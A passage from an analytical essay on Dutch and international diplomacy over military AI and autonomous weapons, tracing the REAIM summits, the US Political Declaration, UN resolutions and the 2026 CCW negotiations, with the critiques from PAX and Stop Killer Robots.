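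No statement by PAX on the summit's outcome has been found in Dutch or English. Its policy brief makes clear that the Call to Action lacked the prohibitions and duties PAX wanted, but PAX may still have seen some use in it as a first step. The Stop Killer Robots coalition responded, but its response is not evidence of what PAX thought.

### The American declaration

Stop Killer Robots directed its sharpest criticism at the Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy, which the US State Department presented on the day the summit closed. Like the Call to Action, the declaration was non-binding, but its twelve guidelines dealt directly with how states should behave.

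Inside Unmanned Systems' *State Department Issues Declaration on Military Use of AI and Autonomy* lists measures in the US declaration. States should carry out legal reviews and have senior officials oversee weapons and other high-consequence uses. They should test systems throughout their life and be able to deactivate any that show unintended behaviour. Personnel should exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment", and people should keep control over all actions critical to decisions on using nuclear weapons.

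Under these guidelines, the army would need to review the invented munition's legality and be able to shut it down if it malfunctioned. The army could still use both versions, because the guidelines neither ban weapons that target people nor limit the area and duration of a search.

Just Security considered the American text more specific and ambitious than the Call to Action and noted that neither document referred to the other. Hoekstra nevertheless thanked the United States at the closing session for having "already responded to our call to action" and promised it his full support.

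Stop Killer Robots' *USA announces feeble Political Declaration as international momentum for new Treaty on* (2023) ranked the American commitments among the weakest any state had proposed in the UN talks. Ousman Noor, who handled the coalition's relations with governments, called the declaration "the most backwards position seen from any state, in years", according to Gizmodo Australia. The coalition argued that the United States had retreated from its own earlier proposal, made in Geneva with five allies, that states prohibit some autonomous weapons and regulate others.

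The declaration contains less than that proposal, but the United States had not abandoned its position in Geneva. In May 2023, it and six other states submitted draft articles there that again covered prohibited weapons, according to *The United States Unveils Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial* (2023), published for the American Society of International Law. But those articles spelled out existing law, and the United States still opposed a binding agreement.

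Stop Killer Robots also criticised the Call to Action, but more briefly. It described both texts as "vague and incoherent visions" of responsible military AI and complained that presenting them together at the closing ceremony had kept participants from discussing either in depth. The governments' consultations before the summit did not give those participants that chance.

The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Plan for "Responsible Military Use of AI" Constructive but Inadequate* (2023) was milder about the declaration, calling it both a positive signal and an inadequate response. Human Rights Watch challenged the United States to define "appropriate", iTnews Asia reported.

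No other state publicly joined the declaration when it appeared. The United States issued a revised version in November 2023, and *The Next Step in Military AI Multilateralism* (Depp 2024) reports that more than fifty countries had signed by March 2024. To win this support, the United States dropped the guideline on nuclear weapons, because many signatories feared that agreeing to limits on such weapons would legitimise them. Other changes made the text slightly stricter. For example, the methods and data used to develop military AI now had to be transparent to defence personnel as well as auditable.

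### The ministers' answer

Four days after the summit, Alexander Hammelburg of D66 asked why the government had not sought a political commitment to ban fully autonomous weapons and strictly regulate AI in the defence industry. Hoekstra and Ollongren replied on 11 April (Hammelburg, Hoekstra and Ollongren, *Vragen van het lid Hammelburg (D66) aan de Ministers van Buitenlandse Zaken*, 2023). They wrote that they had deliberately chosen a broad and inclusive approach to move the subject up the international agenda, improve understanding and so contribute to stronger regulation "in time". They said this had brought in the United States and China, which they called the most important investors. The ministers considered the Call to Action compatible with their work for a ban on weapons that cannot comply with international law, and said they would continue that work at the UN.

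The ministers would almost certainly have lost the American endorsement if they had committed to a treaty. But the agreement between the United States and China was limited. China's representative, Tan Jian, told the summit that countries should oppose the pursuit of "absolute military advantage and hegemony through AI", according to iTnews Asia. Yet China endorsed a text that warns of the military disadvantage of adopting AI too slowly. Both countries could probably sign because the text lets each decide what counts as responsible.

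The broad approach also failed to win over some of the states most committed to a ban. Like Brazil and South Africa, Austria did not endorse the Call to Action, according to Just Security. The later success of the American declaration suggests that the Dutch could have asked for more without losing most of their supporters. More than fifty states accepted its guidelines on testing, legal review and the oversight of weapons, although that does not show that China would have.

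The promise of stronger regulation "in time" is the weakest part of the reply. None of the 25 points mentions regulation as a goal. Stronger regulation was therefore an aim of the Dutch government that the other supporters had not agreed to.

The ministers were more convincing when they denied that the Call to Action replaced the UN talks, because nothing in it prevents a state from negotiating a treaty. But they also told Hammelburg that the Netherlands was working for international agreements on autonomous weapons partly by organising REAIM. That is hard to reconcile with a final text that does not mention such weapons.

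The critics were right about what the Call to Action lacked. They feared it would delay a treaty or encourage investment in autonomous weapons, while the ministers hoped it would lead to firmer rules. Whether any of this happens depends on how governments behave afterwards. Hoekstra called the conference "only the starting point of a long process" and announced a Global Commission to study the open questions.

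## What the voluntary route has produced since 2023

Hoekstra and Ollongren promised stronger regulation "in time" but gave no date. Since then there have been two more summits, a commission report, two UN resolutions on military AI and a long series of talks in Geneva. By December 2026 none of this had produced a binding rule on military AI or autonomous weapons.

### Seoul and A Coruña

South Korea hosted the second summit in Seoul in September 2024, with the Netherlands as co-host. Sixty-one states signed its outcome text, the Blueprint for Action, according to *Internationale Veiligheidsstrategie* (2025), a letter to parliament from the Dutch Ministries of Defence and Foreign Affairs dated 15 December 2025. The ministers summarise the Blueprint as covering the explainability, traceability and reliability of AI, data management, and human involvement in the use of autonomous functions.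 The inclusion of human involvement brought REAIM closer to PAX's concerns than the Call to Action had, but the Blueprint is not binding either.

Spain hosted the third summit in A Coruña on 4 and 5 February 2026. In its outcome text, the 28-point Pathways to Action, the supporters of REAIM wrote that it was time to put the principles of the first two texts into practice. The Pathways is much more specific than the Call to Action. It recommends that states:

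- test each system and tie it to the uses for which they have tested it
- review the legality of weapons that use AI
- keep audit trails and report incidents
- set out clear chains of command
- appoint an official to coordinate the responsible use of military AI

States should also consider arrangements for communicating in a crisis, and exchange their methods for legal reviews where national security allows.

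The legal force of the text has not changed, and a state can endorse the Pathways without carrying out any of the recommendations. Every recommendation uses the verb "invite", and some are weakened further by a second verb, such as "consider" for risk assessments or "encourage" for the appointment of the official.

The text prohibits nothing and mentions autonomous weapons only once, in the name of the UN expert group that discusses them. It refers to human judgement but not to human control. Under its terms, software that supports decisions should not replace human judgement, and the degree of human involvement should be "appropriate", taking account of factors such as training and fatigue. This is useful for an officer who approves a list of targets at the end of a long shift, a case that PAX's treaty hardly covers. But an army that followed all 28 points could still launch a munition that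 searches for human profiles, provided existing law allowed the attack.

As the texts became more specific, the great powers dropped out:

| Summit | Text | Endorsing states | United States | China |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The Hague, 2023 | Call to Action | 57 in the first weeks | Yes | Yes |
| Seoul, 2024 | Blueprint for Action | 61 | Yes | No |
| A Coruña, 2026 | Pathways to Action | 40 in February 2026, 45 on an undated list | No | No |

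*The Uncertain Future of the REAIM Summit* (2026), a commentary from RSIS, a school of international studies in Singapore, gives the figure of 40 and puts attendance at 85 states. The higher figure comes from the Spanish foreign ministry's list, REAIM's *A Coruña Declaration* (2026), so a few states probably joined later. The Dutch ministers' success in bringing in both the United States and China lasted for one summit.

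The reasons support fell are less clear. RSIS pointed to worsening relations between the United States and China, strain between the United States and Europe over Greenland and other issues, and a loss of momentum after the summit, which Spain was originally to host in 2025, was delayed. More demanding recommendations may also have put some governments off, although they could have signed without following them.

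The Dutch defence minister was more optimistic. In *Toespraak minister Brekelmans bij Roundtable REAIM*, Brekelmans (2026) told the other delegations that REAIM was "alive, growing stronger, and here to stay". To show the momentum since 2023, he compared the more than 50 countries that had endorsed the Call to Action with the "more than 90 participants" in Seoul, but the second figure counts attendance rather than endorsements. Endorsements rose from 57 for the Call to Action to 61 in Seoul, then fell below both figures in A Coruña. According to RSIS, the A Coruña summit ended with no indication of when or where the next one would take place.

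### The Global Commission and its one treaty

The Global Commission that Hoekstra had announced in The Hague, whose members were independent of the governments, worked for two years. It published its report, *Responsible by Design*, on 23 September 2025, and the Dutch prime minister, Dick Schoof, presented it to the UN General Assembly.

RSIS lists five core recommendations. States should base military AI on ethical principles and international law, and adopt national policies that guarantee human responsibility throughout a system's life. They should also conclude a legally binding agreement to keep human control over decisions to use nuclear weapons, and set up a permanent forum for dialogue and a central network of experts. By RSIS's reading, the Pathways took up only the first two, which were the closest to what states had already endorsed in The Hague.

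The nuclear recommendation is the best test of the Dutch claim because in this case the voluntary route led to a proposal for binding law. The proposal covered only a single decision that few governments would openly want to leave to a machine, but the states in A Coruña still left it out. RSIS did not find this surprising, since every nuclear-armed state had voted against or abstained on a 2025 General Assembly resolution about AI and nuclear weapons. The American declaration had similarly lost its guideline on the subject in 2023.

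The Dutch government seems to have got less than it wanted on a network of experts. Brekelmans asked the summit to create one that would build on the Commission's work, but the Pathways mentions only looser arrangements, such as hubs for sharing knowledge and directories of contacts.

### Military AI on the UN agenda

Supporters of REAIM have a stronger case when they point to the UN. The Netherlands and South Korea sponsored General Assembly resolutions on military AI in 2024 and 2025, and both passed by large majorities. The first affirmed that international law applies throughout the life of a military AI system and asked the Secretary-General to collect the views of states and others, which he published in June 2025. The second called for three days of informal discussion in Geneva, which the UN scheduled for June 2026. RSIS regards the resolutions as a way to bring ideas from the summits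 to states that had not taken part.

The Dutch Ministries of Defence and Foreign Affairs also reported regional consultations in Geneva, Islamabad and Nairobi, and a Dutch blueprint that other defence organisations can use to write their own responsible AI policies. Pakistan and Kenya, which hosted two of the consultations, later endorsed the Pathways. The consultations may have contributed to these endorsements, but two cases are weak evidence.

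The ministers achieved one of their 2023 aims, moving military AI up the international agenda, but so far this has mostly led to further discussion. In December 2024 the Tweede Kamer adopted a motion by Olger van Dijk of the party NSC, asking the government to keep its leading role and to arrive at international norms "if possible". The ministers answered a year later that diverging geopolitical interests limited the prospects for such norms, and that AI's many civilian uses and rapid development made regulation complex. They still promised "ambitious but feasible" steps that would contribute to international regulation.

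### A draft under Dutch chairmanship

The ministers treat autonomous weapons as a separate subject that complements the talks on military AI. Discussion of these weapons remained in the CCW, where the Netherlands chaired the expert group from 2024 to 2026. The Dutch government had refused to start a treaty process outside the CCW, and as chair it was now responsible for getting a result there. It sought consensus on the elements of a possible future instrument, including a definition, human judgement and control, prohibitions and regulations.

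By September 2025 the group had a working draft that contained much of PAX's thinking. Roos Boer of PAX addressed the group that month on behalf of Stop Killer Robots. She welcomed the draft's limits on the types of target and on the duration, area and scale of an operation, and its attention to predictability and to ethical as well as legal assessments. She asked states to keep these elements as a basis for negotiating a treaty.

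Boer objected that states had removed the idea of a general prohibition on systems without meaningful human control. They had also tied human control more closely to compliance with existing law, whereas the coalition wanted it to reflect what people find ethically unacceptable even if it is legal. A new paragraph would limit the use of machine learning to select targets during an operation, but Boer did not think a limit was enough to ensure that users still understood and controlled the weapon. The draft also did not ban targeting people, and she called such a ban the only ethically and legally viable response. In its own name, PAX urged states to begin negotiating a treaty after more than ten years of talks, and pointed to the consequences of military AI in Gaza and Ukraine.

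The group adopted its final text a year later, on 5 September 2026. The Dutch foreign minister, Tom Berendsen, announced that 128 states had reached consensus and called it an important step, according to *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (2026), an AFP report in The Express Tribune. The number is less impressive than it sounds because the CCW has 128 parties, and any text it adopts by consensus has the support of all of them, including those that want as little as possible. Nicole van Rooijen, the director of Stop Killer Robots, accused the United States, Russia and their allies of trying to weaken the text.

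The Hague Insider's *Consensus in Geneva* (2026) reported that diplomats and arms control experts saw the non-binding text as the most substantial progress in more than a decade. They and Van Rooijen could both be right. The eleven guiding principles of 2019 had set a low standard for progress, and a shared definition would be useful in any later treaty, wherever states negotiated it.

### The Review Conference of November 2026

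The CCW's Review Conference, held in Geneva from 16 to 21 November, had to decide what to do with the text. Support for rules had grown a little by then. That autumn, 163 states backed a resolution on autonomous weapons in the General Assembly's First Committee, which handles disarmament, according to Stop Killer Robots' *163 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons*. In 2025 the number was 156. No state can veto a General Assembly resolution, but these resolutions are not binding.

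Seven countries (Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama) proposed that the conference open negotiations. Nearly 100 states supported negotiating binding rules, according to The Brussels Times' *UN reaches agreement at conference on 'killer robots'* (2026). This measures support for a treaty better than the General Assembly vote does, because these states were asking for a mandate that would have committed them to work on one.

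*Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) describes how the proposal became weaker. By Thursday evening, "consider and formulate" had appeared as an alternative to "negotiate", and "instrument or instruments" as an alternative to "protocol", the CCW's name for a binding agreement. At about two o'clock on Saturday morning, the proposal before delegates was to negotiate an instrument that would include "prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly objected to those words and to "negotiate". By half past three, the proposal no longer included the prohibitions, and states would "elaborate" the instrument rather than negotiate it.

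Magnus Løvold writes for Lex International, which campaigns for a treaty, and his account of the closed meeting relies partly on what delegates told each other in the corridors. But the Associated Press also reported, in ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026), that states agreed to work out a possible accord by 2028 without committing to binding rules. Løvold blames the United States as well as Russia, though most of the objections he describes in detail were Russian.

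Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's head of disarmament, called the outcome a significant achievement but said people could see the glass as half full or half empty. The International Committee of the Red Cross regretted the lack of a clear and immediate mandate to negotiate the binding rules it had long called for (ICRC, 2026). Stop Killer Robots complained of a "watered-down mandate". States will now at least draft a text that could still become a binding protocol, but they must draft it by consensus, so Russia and the United States can each block a binding protocol.

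Kayser and Van Dort of PAX had warned in 2022 of such a Russian veto, while Hoekstra hoped the war in Ukraine might encourage states to talk. States were still holding talks four years later, but Russia would not accept the word "negotiate".

### Whether the summits made a difference

The Dutch government did not invite Russia to The Hague, so REAIM could hardly have softened the Russian position. The United States took part and endorsed the first two texts, yet The Express Tribune quoted Lex International naming it among the key opponents of negotiations in September 2026. The summits may have made some governments more willing to accept binding rules on autonomous weapons, but not those that were withholding their consent.

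The critics' fear that voluntary pledges would replace a treaty has not come true either, at least among the treaty's most active supporters. Four of the seven countries that proposed negotiations in November had endorsed the Pathways nine months earlier, including Austria, which had not endorsed the Call to Action. These governments evidently saw no conflict between the pledges and a treaty. A government less interested in a treaty might still use REAIM as an excuse to avoid one.

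The Netherlands was not among the seven, possibly because it had chaired the expert group until September. Its policy may also explain its absence. In its letter of December 2025, the cabinet considered it important that states which develop or use autonomous weapons take part in any new mandate. The November outcome met that condition only because the other states gave up the wording Russia objected to.

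The same letter shows how much more prominent the military case for AI has become. The ministers wrote that the Netherlands must not fall behind in the competition for AI capabilities, and that the defence ministry would invest in them. In A Coruña, Brekelmans called it unacceptable to entrust life-and-death decisions to machines without proper human control, but said that regulation "must be practical". He opened with Operation Spiderweb, the Ukrainian attack of June 2025. By his account, 117 drones navigated autonomously, recognised Russian bombers and struck them. If nobody approved the individual strikes, the drones were autonomous weapons by PAX's definition. The treaty PAX wants might have allowed them because their targets were aircraft, but only if the operators kept meaningful human control.

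Dutch scientists asked their government for a firmer commitment in December 2020, before any of the summits. The open letter by van Harmelen, Royakkers and colleagues, *Open brief aan de regering over autonome wapens*, called for a preemptive ban on autonomous weapons and a declaration that the Netherlands would never develop, acquire or deploy them. More than 150 specialists in AI and robotics signed it, according to PAX's *Dutch scientists call for ban on killer robots*. The cabinet accepted a ban on fully autonomous weapons in 2022, but its letter of December 2025 contains no such declaration.

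PAX's route might not have worked better. The rivalry and wars that reduced support for REAIM also drove five European states out of the landmine treaty, and they would have hindered negotiations outside the CCW too. Løvold argues that states serious about protecting people from these weapons must now pursue rules elsewhere. The nearly 100 countries that wanted to negotiate in November would be the obvious candidates, but they asked for a treaty in a forum that includes the great powers. It is unknown how many of them would accept limits on their own weapons without Russia and the United States, because no government has yet offered them that choice.
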